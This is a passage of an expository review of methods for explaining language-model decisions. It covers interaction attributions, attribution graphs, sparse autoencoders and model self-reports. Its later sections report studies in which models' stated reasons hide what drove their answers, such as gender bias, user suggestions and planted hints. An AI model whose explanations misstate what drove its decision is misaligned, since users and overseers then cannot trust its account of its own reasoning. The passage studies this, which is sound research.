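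For a text of 1,000 words, switching one word at a time would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX needs about 55 because it switches sets of words chosen using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy channels. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the other buckets and repeats the search. The full procedure still takes about 43,000 runs of the model for a text of that length.

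Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT's classifications of film reviews and on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's answers to two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a passage. The table gives the R² of each explanation on randomly masked copies of the inputs. An empty cell means there were too many pairs to compute.

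| Input | Number of features | Additive fit | Fit with all pairs | SPEX | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (words) | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews (words) | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (words) | 256–511 | 0.62 | | 0.76 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
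| HotpotQA (sentences) | 64–127 | 0.53 | | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| DROP (words) | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | | 0.55 | −0.23 |

The value of joint effects should be measured by SPEX's lead over the additive fit, not its lead over SHAP. SHAP and the additive fit both give weights only to single factors, yet for the longest reviews SHAP scores −17.31 and the additive fit scores 0.59. SHAP does badly here because a complete list has to match the model's output exactly when nothing is masked and when everything is, and most masked copies are far from either case. The additive fit already captures more than half of the variation in the model's output for film reviews of every length.

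Joint effects matter more for questions that require the model to combine facts. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, R² rises from 0.38 for the additive fit to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with groups of three and 0.84 with groups of four. Computing every pair or triple, where feasible, sometimes works slightly better than SPEX, so SPEX's main advantage is that it also works on long inputs.

Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on a modified trolley puzzle, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model had to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative weights to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences had a negative joint effect with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

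The small Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative entries for this model to many words in a final remark that pulling the lever might strain an unstretched muscle. This is surprising because the remark is a reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted the remark, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This is a useful check on the explanation, but it covers only one puzzle and mostly confirms the entries for single words.

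### Saving runs with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs for one explanation are too many for a large model. ProxySPEX, the later method by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many to match SPEX. It works as follows:

1. Mask a random selection of the features, each with probability one half, and run the model on the masked copy. Repeat this a few thousand times.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the model's output from which features are present.
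3. Convert the trees exactly into the same kind of terms that SPEX uses.
4. Keep the terms with the largest coefficients and, if it helps, refit their sizes to the recorded outputs.

Decision trees are suitable because they build up combinations one feature at a time. This works best if, whenever a combination is among the largest terms, its smaller parts are too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They removed one feature at a time from each combination among the largest terms, and found that the remaining combination was also among the largest terms more than 80% of the time on average.

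The finding suggests that rules like exclusive-or, whose smaller parts do not have large coefficients, are uncommon among the large effects. It does not show that the smaller parts usually have effects of their own. An AND of three factors would score 100% on this test because all its coefficients are equally large, even though its factors have no separate effects. In simulations with unrelated groups of five features, the trees did poorly.

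Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a sparse additive fit on film reviews, two question-answering datasets (HotpotQA and DROP) and captioned images from MS-COCO. DistilBERT classified the reviews, and CLIP matched the images with captions. For the questions, the paper's main text lists the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, but its appendix lists the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for both datasets. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the additive fit. For the reviews, which had 256 to 512 words, and the captioned images, about 200 terms were enough to match the full set.

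Random masking removes about half the input, so these figures are limited evidence of what would happen if only one particular word were removed. For a 300-word review, more than 99% of the copies are missing between 125 and 175 words, and the fit and the test almost never include a copy missing only a single word.

The gain from joint effects may well be smaller for such light edits, because a sum fits even a strict AND rule much better when few factors are missing. The models are also small, and the experiments don't show whether larger models combine more or less of their input.

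### Rules instead of weights

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, explain a decision with an if-then rule. Suppose a classifier scores a review 0 if it contains neither "not" nor "bad", −1 if it contains only "not", −2 if it contains only "bad" and +1 if it contains both. The Shapley weights for "not bad" are +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", as if "bad" made no difference. An anchor would instead be the rule that if a review contains both words, the classifier labels it positive.

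An anchor can also distinguish AND from OR. If a lender requires both a guarantor and collateral, the rule has to include both, but if either is enough, the rule needs only one. But an anchor doesn't show how much each factor contributes or what would happen if its conditions no longer held.

Anchors may also have exceptions. For our applicant, an anchor might be that the lender refuses anyone who earns $40,000 and has missed three payments. This rule holds only for people with less than 15 years of credit history. If they make up 95% of the people used to test the rule, it is right 95% of the time. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) counts anchors among the methods that remain largely heuristic and offer no provable guarantee.

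### Models that are sums by design

Instead of finding joint effects in a finished model, developers can limit them in advance. They build the model as

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T),

where each term depends on one small set of features T. In a neural additive model, each term is a small neural network. If every set contains one feature, the model is additive. Allowing pairs or larger groups often makes it more accurate. On a bike-rental dataset, Refaeli and colleagues report scores of 0.916 with pairs, 0.918 with groups of three and 0.930 with groups of four.

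A list of these terms shows exactly how the model calculates its score. A bank could build our scorecard with the condition from two terms, one for credit history and one for income combined with missed payments, and show the second as a chart with the drop at $45,000. If the model also has a term for income alone, the same scores can be produced by different lists, because we can add any function of income to that term and subtract it from the joint term. Developers therefore need a convention for dividing income's effect between the two terms.

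Refaeli and colleagues ask a simple question that can be very hard to answer, even with an exact list: what is the smallest set of factors that guarantees a decision, however the others vary within a permitted range?

This is easy for the original scorecard. Our applicant is 18 points short of approval. Suppose the best values she could have are an income of $50,000, a history of nine years and one missed payment, which would add 10, 6 and 20 points respectively. We leave out factors, starting with the smallest possible gain, as long as the gains from those left out total less than 18 points. Income and history together could add only 16, so her missed payments alone guarantee the refusal.

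With the condition on income, we can't add the gains this way. A higher income could add 40 points and fewer missed payments 20, but the two together could add only 40. With many overlapping combinations, we may have to try a huge number of sets.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that this difficulty arises even when each term involves at most some fixed number of features. Checking whether one set of features guarantees the decision is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. For an additive model, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the model's size. For a model with interactions, it can grow exponentially, under standard assumptions about computation. The proof turns a logical formula made of ANDs joined by OR into a model with one term for each AND. It does not specify the fixed number of features, so it does not show that pairs are enough to cause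 the difficulty.

This result describes the worst case, and the paper gives two ways around it. If the features fall into small groups that share no terms, a method can analyse each group separately and find the smallest set with few checks. Otherwise, it can use a stricter test in which a feature may take different values in different terms. Any set that passes this test guarantees the decision, but a smaller set may also guarantee it.

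The researchers tried both approaches on nine tabular datasets with models limited to pairs of features. For German loan applicants, the method for separate groups needed 31% of the features on average, while two methods that remove features one by one needed 66% and 55%. The guarantees covered only small changes to the input, and the checking software cannot handle today's largest networks.

### Can a person use 200 terms?

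A list of 200 entries that includes combinations can be shorter than an ordinary list, which has one weight per word and so has 400 entries for a 400-word review. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX used an average of 82 terms and fitted the outputs better than the additive fit did.

The terms are also hard to read because a coefficient in SPEX or ProxySPEX doesn't give the effect of adding a combination. The sign of its term flips each time one of the features appears or disappears. Software can convert the terms into ordinary joint effects, but a single term with five features then contributes to as many as 31 entries. To predict the effect of removing one word, a reader has to find and add up every entry that contains it.

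Both research teams acknowledge that people find joint effects harder to work with than single weights. Sanchez and Yu, one of whom helped develop both methods, write that complex combinations of words or phrases remain difficult for researchers to interpret. SPEX recovered many of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. But Sanchez and Yu point out that the annotators had marked these sentences as a simple set, not as combinations, so the match is weak evidence that the combinations make sense to people. They give a rating of "Unaddressed" to the question of whether different users would understand the output in the same way.

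People can use joint effects when there are few of them and the features have clear meanings. Sanchez and Yu describe iterative Random Forest, a method based on decision trees that gives biologists a ranked list of simple rules about genes. In a study of a heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations that a version of the method suggested. This shows that experts can act on a few combinations, although the experiments didn't test whether the rules describe a model faithfully.

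For a long text, it seems more practical to let a computer use the 200 terms. Butler and colleagues do this by searching the terms for the group of words whose removal would change the output most. Removing the words found with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those found with the additive fit. A person can then read the short list of words and test it by running the model once without them.

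## Do lists of a model's internal features do better?

A network that responds to a combination of factors has to compute that combination somewhere. Researchers can try to find it inside the network and list it as a separate entry, rather than infer it from thousands of masked copies of a text.

The lender's scorecard shows why this is attractive. Suppose a small network computes the score in three steps, with income in thousands of dollars:

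h = max(0, income − 45)
m = max(0, missed payments − 100h)
score = 20 + income + 2 × history − 10m

Once income is slightly above $45,000, h sets m to zero. Below that, m is the number of missed payments. The score is now a sum of income, history and m, and for our applicant it is 20 + 40 + 12 − 30 = 42. The joint effect, which the Shapley value divided between income and missed payments, is now in a single entry.

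But this sum doesn't show what m depends on. Anyone who saw only the last line would expect a raise of $10,000 to add 10 points, but it would actually add 40. So an explanation also has to show how the network computes m.

### Finding the internal features

The neurons in a real network come without labels. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts. One suspected reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons.

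A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the internal state x, the row of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer, and re-expresses it as a much longer row a in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the state from the few active entries:

a = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Va + c.

Here σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to keep the error ‖x − x̂‖² small, with a penalty for many active entries. For example, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns the 768 numbers of a GPT-2 state into 32,768 entries. Researchers call these entries features, but "internal features" avoids confusion with the words of the input.

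People label an internal feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. These texts show when the feature is active but not what it does, and the labels can be wrong even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

The features may also be too narrow. The same team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes with "during". A feature for "the next word is 'during'" should have been active on all twelve, but no internal feature was.

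A more basic dispute is whether the autoencoder discovers the network's own units at all. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues from the same year, in which autoencoders that started from different random numbers found different sets of features. Random autoencoders also matched properly trained ones on some standard tests. A list of internal features may therefore depend partly on which autoencoder produced it.

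### From a list to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published a way to trace how internal features produce one another and finally the output. They call the result an attribution graph. Between its attention layers, a transformer has MLP layers, which process each token's information separately. The method works as follows:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the MLP layers will output. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active per token.
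2. Run the original model on one prompt and record how each token divides its attention. Keep these shares fixed from then on, along with the factors by which the model rescales its internal states.
3. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, add the difference back as an error term.
4. Calculate how much each active internal feature, input token and error term contributes to each later internal feature and to the output.
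5. Discard the least influential parts, and group internal features with similar roles by hand.

The contribution of a source s to a target t in step 4 is

A = aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of the source and wₛₜ adds up all the direct connections between the two. The contributions to a target add up exactly to its input. A threshold then decides whether the target becomes active.

That threshold lets joint effects have their own entries. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimates the answer and another finds its last digit. The second path contains a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which behaves like an AND rule.

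The network needs such intermediate steps because one layer of weighted factors, with a threshold on their sum, can't recognise a total such as 5. Suppose a unit is active when its weighted sum is positive, and that it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its sums for these two problems add up to the same amount as its sums for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each number appears once in each pair of problems. That amount is positive, so the unit must also be wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

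### What makes the sums exact

The error terms make the replacement's output exactly match the original model's, and they would do so even if the transcoder had no internal features. Without error terms or frozen attention, the best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model in only half of the test cases. The test used only cases in which the model was right but less than 80% confident.

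A better measure is how much of the influence on the output we can trace back to the prompt. This is 61% in an example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, and the other 39% starts from error terms, which nobody can interpret. When the model refused a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team couldn't trace why it refused.

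Freezing the attention can give wrong predictions when a word is deleted. In the earlier review "fine, dreadful", the words have values of +1 and −3 and get a quarter and three quarters of the attention. With these shares fixed, the contributions are 0.25 and −2.25, which add up exactly to the output of −2. If we delete "dreadful", the frozen sum predicts 0.25, but the real output is 1 because "fine" now gets all the attention.

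So the additive account is exact because the method has removed the part of the computation that depends on context. Sometimes that part is what we wanted to understand. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked the right option.

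The graph can also leave out a condition because it normally includes only active features. For our applicant, h is zero, so a graph of the lender's network would connect missed payments to m and m to the score but omit the income rule that could switch m off. A reader would still expect the raise to add only 10 points, even though every number in the graph would be right.

Ameisen and colleagues found a real case of this. Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features for "can't answer", and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question therefore requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

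### Explaining the attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention. Before the model turns its attention scores into shares, the score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of internal features, with one member of each pair from the attending token and one from the token it attends to:

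score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activities of the two features, uᵢ and vⱼ are their directions in the internal state, and W belongs to the attention head, one of the units that work in parallel in an attention layer. No list of single features could describe this score, because each of its terms multiplies the activities of two features.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" for these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that respond to a feature for "correct answer".

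The new method explains attention scores but does not directly explain the final shares of attention, for which all the tokens compete. It also replaces the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so contributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear. It therefore explains attention better but loses some exactness elsewhere.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so a claim about the original model needs a separate test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the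 model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state. A list of weights for the prompt's words could not have shown this, because neither "Texas" nor "California" appears in the prompt.

Other interventions had less predictable results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6" in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have led it to add 6 and 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but it answered 91.

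They also compared predicted and actual effects more broadly. A graph's estimate of how strongly one internal feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the changes were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. The sizes of the effects became especially unreliable.

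These tests are easier to pass than they might seem. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, and for each group they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed during the interventions, so the tests didn't check the effect of shifts in attention. Lindsey and colleagues add that some effects on internal features agree with the graph automatically because of how the intervention works, so they give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which don't have this problem.

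They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work. Anyone with a suitable transcoder can now compute and test such graphs with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*.

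### When other parts of the network compensate

When researchers remove an internal part of a network to measure its effect, the rest of the network can respond to the removal. Suppose an attention head adds 5 points to the score of the right word. If later layers add 4 extra points when the head is removed, the score falls by only 1. A sum of contributions would give the head a weight of 5, and a removal test would give it a weight of 1. Both would be correct, since the first measures the head's direct contribution and the second measures the net effect of removing it.

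McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*. When they disabled an attention layer while a model recalled facts, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to produce such backups. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely word. This could hide part of the effect of disabling a layer, because if that word's score is already weaker, the MLP layers may lower it less.

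We can't correct for self-repair with a fixed factor. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that the compensation for a missing head is incomplete, varies from case to case, and sometimes overshoots.

Kamath and colleagues suspect the same effect occurred in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to change the model's answer, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads.

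If attention heads can replace one another, a list that rates each head separately is a poor guide to which ones a model can do without. Butler and colleagues tested this on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 using ProxySPEX, their method for finding joint effects with decision trees. They switched off different sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep in three early, three middle or three late layers.

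On new questions, the reduced models were more accurate than both those pruned with an additive fit and the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, particularly those between heads in the same layer. The experiment covers only one model and one school subject, but joint effects did matter, as expected when choosing heads to remove together.

### SHAP on internal features

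Another approach applies the usual attribution methods to internal features instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, one linear and one not, to tell positive from negative film reviews using GPT-2's internal features. They weighted the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a form of Gradient × Input. They then changed those features in GPT-2 itself and measured how well the weights predicted the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

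For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the size of the effects on GPT-2, at 0.20 to 0.28, and none reliably predicted the direction of those effects. Part of this gap is expected, because the weights explain the added classifier, and GPT-2 may not use the same information.

The result for direction also has a simpler explanation. These weights were averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, the average SHAP weight of an internal feature is

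w × (its average in the test sentences − its average in the baseline sentences),

where w is the classifier's coefficient. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly a matter of chance. The coefficients themselves had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. SHAP weights for single sentences had a small positive correlation with it, about 0.1.

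In another test, the researchers either added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the internal features whose activity had changed above the others. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

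Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes many small changes, each too slight to detect. Similarly, the methods found planted watermarks in photographs more easily than their absence. But the score for insertions is hard to interpret, because the averaged SHAP list, which is the same for every sentence, also scored 0.792. The inserted clauses may have changed internal features that tend to have large weights anyway.

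This small study, by an independent researcher and a co-author at Durham University, covers one layer of one old model on one task. It is a reason to test SHAP weights on internal features before relying on them, but it is weak evidence about how well they would work on a current model.

### Training a model so that its attributions hold

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, argue that these difficulties come from explaining a model that nobody trained to be explained. They define an attribution as faithful with respect to a stated family of interventions, such as masking a word or changing an internal concept, if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect on the output within a tolerance ξ:

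|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

Validity requires that the model's training included inputs or internal states altered in this way. This definition is useful because the developer must state which changes the explanation covers.

Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learns by filling in masked words. A masked word is therefore a normal input for it, which removes the usual objection that a removal test measures the model's reaction to strange text. Just before the output, the model also passes its internal state through a layer of named concepts. The score of each possible next token y is exactly

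score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't cover. The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which the team compiled with other AI models and used to label the training text.

Guide Labs tested its own model, Steerling-8B, and reports that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company also reports that in smaller training runs, adding the concept layer slightly reduced performance by an amount that didn't grow with scale, while larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder ρ.

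The exact sum is a more modest achievement than it appears, because the last step of an ordinary transformer is already a sum over the numbers in its final internal state. Steerling-8B gives parts of that sum names that people chose before training, so they can predict exactly the effect of turning a concept up or down at that layer. The sum doesn't explain how the layers below produced the concept from the words of the prompt, just as the lender's last line doesn't show where m comes from. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

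Training with masks also doesn't remove joint effects between words. Steerling-8B's weight for a word is how much the score changes when only that word is masked, so two remarks that can replace each other still get weights near zero.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its weight would correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down, but a reader couldn't tell from the label that gender had contributed to the answer.

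## Can a language model report its own weights?

We can also get a list of weights by asking the model for one. Someone who uses a language model to choose between two flats can ask how much the rent and the noise each counted. This takes one more question and doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

A model's own answer might be better than an outsider's because of what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with hunger. You know directly that you are hungry, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or measurements of your body. A language model might have a similar advantage, because the numbers that produce its choice are inside the network that writes the report. But the network has also learned from many human explanations of choices, so it can write a plausible one without using those numbers.

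### Weights that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that common sense can't predict. They invented 100 customers, each of whom buys one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five weights for each customer at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He prefers whichever condo has the larger total

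Σ ωᵢoᵢ,

where ωᵢ is his weight for attribute i and oᵢ is the condo's value for that attribute, put on a common scale. The team then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on 50 choices by each customer. The models saw the choices but never the weights.

A model may not learn the assigned weights exactly, so the researchers had to find out which weights it actually used. They had it make 50 new choices for each customer and fitted a logistic regression to them:

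log odds of choosing a over b = β₀ + β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅, with dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ).

The coefficients β₁ to β₅ are the estimated weights. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked it to report how heavily it weighted each attribute, without saying which option it would choose. The model therefore couldn't infer its weights from its earlier choices. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

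| Compared with the estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original models, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the fine-tuned models | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New customers, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New customers, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

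The original models could only guess, and their reports barely correlated with the weights. The fine-tuned models did much better, but a correlation of 0.54 means their reports account for only 29% of the variation in the weights, so a single reported weight can be far off.

The researchers trained the models to report accurately by showing them the assigned weights of half the customers, then tested them on the other half. The models' reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in that test. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

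The training also improved reports about customers for whom the models had learned no special preferences, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. This result is harder to interpret because a model chooses for Valjean according to its own idea of what he would like, and it could use common sense to produce both the choice and the report. Some of the improvement may come from learning to express such ideas as numbers between −100 and 100.

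### A form with no space for a condition

The customers' preferences were designed as weighted sums of attributes, so the experiment can't show whether a model can report a rule that depends on context. The regression also had no interaction terms, and the models had to answer with exactly one number per attribute.

Suppose we fine-tuned a model on the decisions of our lender who counts missed payments only when income is below $45,000. If half of the applicants earn less than that, and missed payments are unrelated to income, a weighted sum fitted to the lender's scores gives about −5 points per missed payment. The real effect is −10 for applicants below the threshold and 0 for the rest. If we checked the model's reported weights against the fitted ones, −5 would be marked correct even though it is wrong for every applicant. A model that could state the income condition would be unable to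 include it in a list of weights.

Researchers could test this with the same design by also choosing the condition (for instance, the income limit) at random and asking the model to state it.

### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for privileged access by comparing a model's explanations of itself with another model's explanations of it. They ran experiments on a target model and trained explainer models to predict the results.

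In one task, the target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the answer would then be. In another, the target completed a sentence about Paris while the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the state from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict the effect on the completion. The target was Qwen3-8B, an open model. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

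| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing an internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The hint task, unlike the condo experiment, covers interactions between factors. The same hint may change the answer to a hard question but not to an easy one, so a correct prediction must account for the combined effect of the hint and the question. The prediction is still about only one removal and doesn't state a rule.

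The untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half of the cases. In this test, the model used whatever access it has to its own processing only after it was trained to do so.

The third task was to describe what the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. A judge model scored Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features at 76 out of 100 and Qwen's descriptions of them at 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 after the researchers trained a translation between the two models' internal states. An older model, Llama-3-8B, scored 77, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B. Similar internal states therefore seem to matter more than being the same model.

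Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with its internal states in its own format, while any other model needs them translated. This explains the results for internal features well, but it works less well for the hint task, where both explainers received only text. In that task, a copy of Qwen could work out what Qwen would answer with and without the hint, and compare the two. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation when discussing a related experiment. It would make the prediction correct without giving the model any insight into why the hint mattered.

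Training a model to explain itself also depends on the outside methods it might replace, because someone must run thousands of experiments to supply the correct answers. Li and colleagues say that users must still check the explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. The skill also does not always transfer. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that an earlier method, which trains a model to describe what fine-tuning has taught it, becomes fragile when the fine-tuning differs from the examples used to train the method.

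### Reasons that leave out a factor

Most people read the reasons a model gives with its answer rather than asking for numerical weights. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported that these reasons can leave out what changed the answer, including social bias and a tendency to agree with the user's suggestion.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) adapted an example from earlier work, asking GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, traits and age, but never gender. In one, it said it preferred the younger candidate for her problem-solving. In another, after the swap, it cited the older candidate's greater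 life experience.

To measure this, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal effect is how far the distribution of answers moves when another language model rewrites the question with a different value for that concept:

effect = average of D(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are the same. For the swap of genders it is

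0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The other number is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, which is zero for gender. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all its concepts.

With this method, they found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures in a test of social bias and were misleading about which evidence had mattered in medical questions.

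The score has two weaknesses. The divergence is never negative, so an explanation can get credit for naming gender even if it gets the direction of the effect wrong. The method also changes only one concept at a time, so when either of two factors is enough for the decision, an explanation that correctly named both would score lower.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer also leave factors out. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that used hints planted in the prompt acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

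Language models' stated reasons for choosing between products are often roughly right. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared how often models mentioned each attribute of a hotel with how much that attribute affected their choices. The rank correlations were between 0.59 and 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence. A traveller would probably expect brand to matter and wouldn't think of list position.

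*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. An additive regression fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones. In 61.0% of cases, the model named the attribute that contributed most in the regression.

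That figure is less impressive than it looks because a model could often agree with the regression by chance. If the model named at random one of the attributes on which its chosen option was better, and the ratings were spread evenly, we estimate that it would agree in roughly 50% to 60% of cases, because the chosen option often has only one or two advantages. GPT-5-mini did much better on policies, reaching 85% when it reasoned first. But the policy attributes were not given random weights, so common sense may have helped.

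Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases in which the model and the regression disagreed. Removing the attribute the regression picked changed the model's choice in 59.2% of them, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. This is better evidence that the stated reasons were wrong, because it doesn't depend on the regression describing the model accurately. But it covers only the cases of disagreement, and the models tested are well behind the leading ones of 2026.

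### Self-knowledge or a plausible guess

A model can report its weights accurately by guessing from common sense if it decides in the way people expect. But the guess fails when the model relies on something unexpected, such as list position or a candidate's gender, which is when people most need an explanation. So how a model arrives at an accurate report matters even to people who don't care whether machines can introspect.

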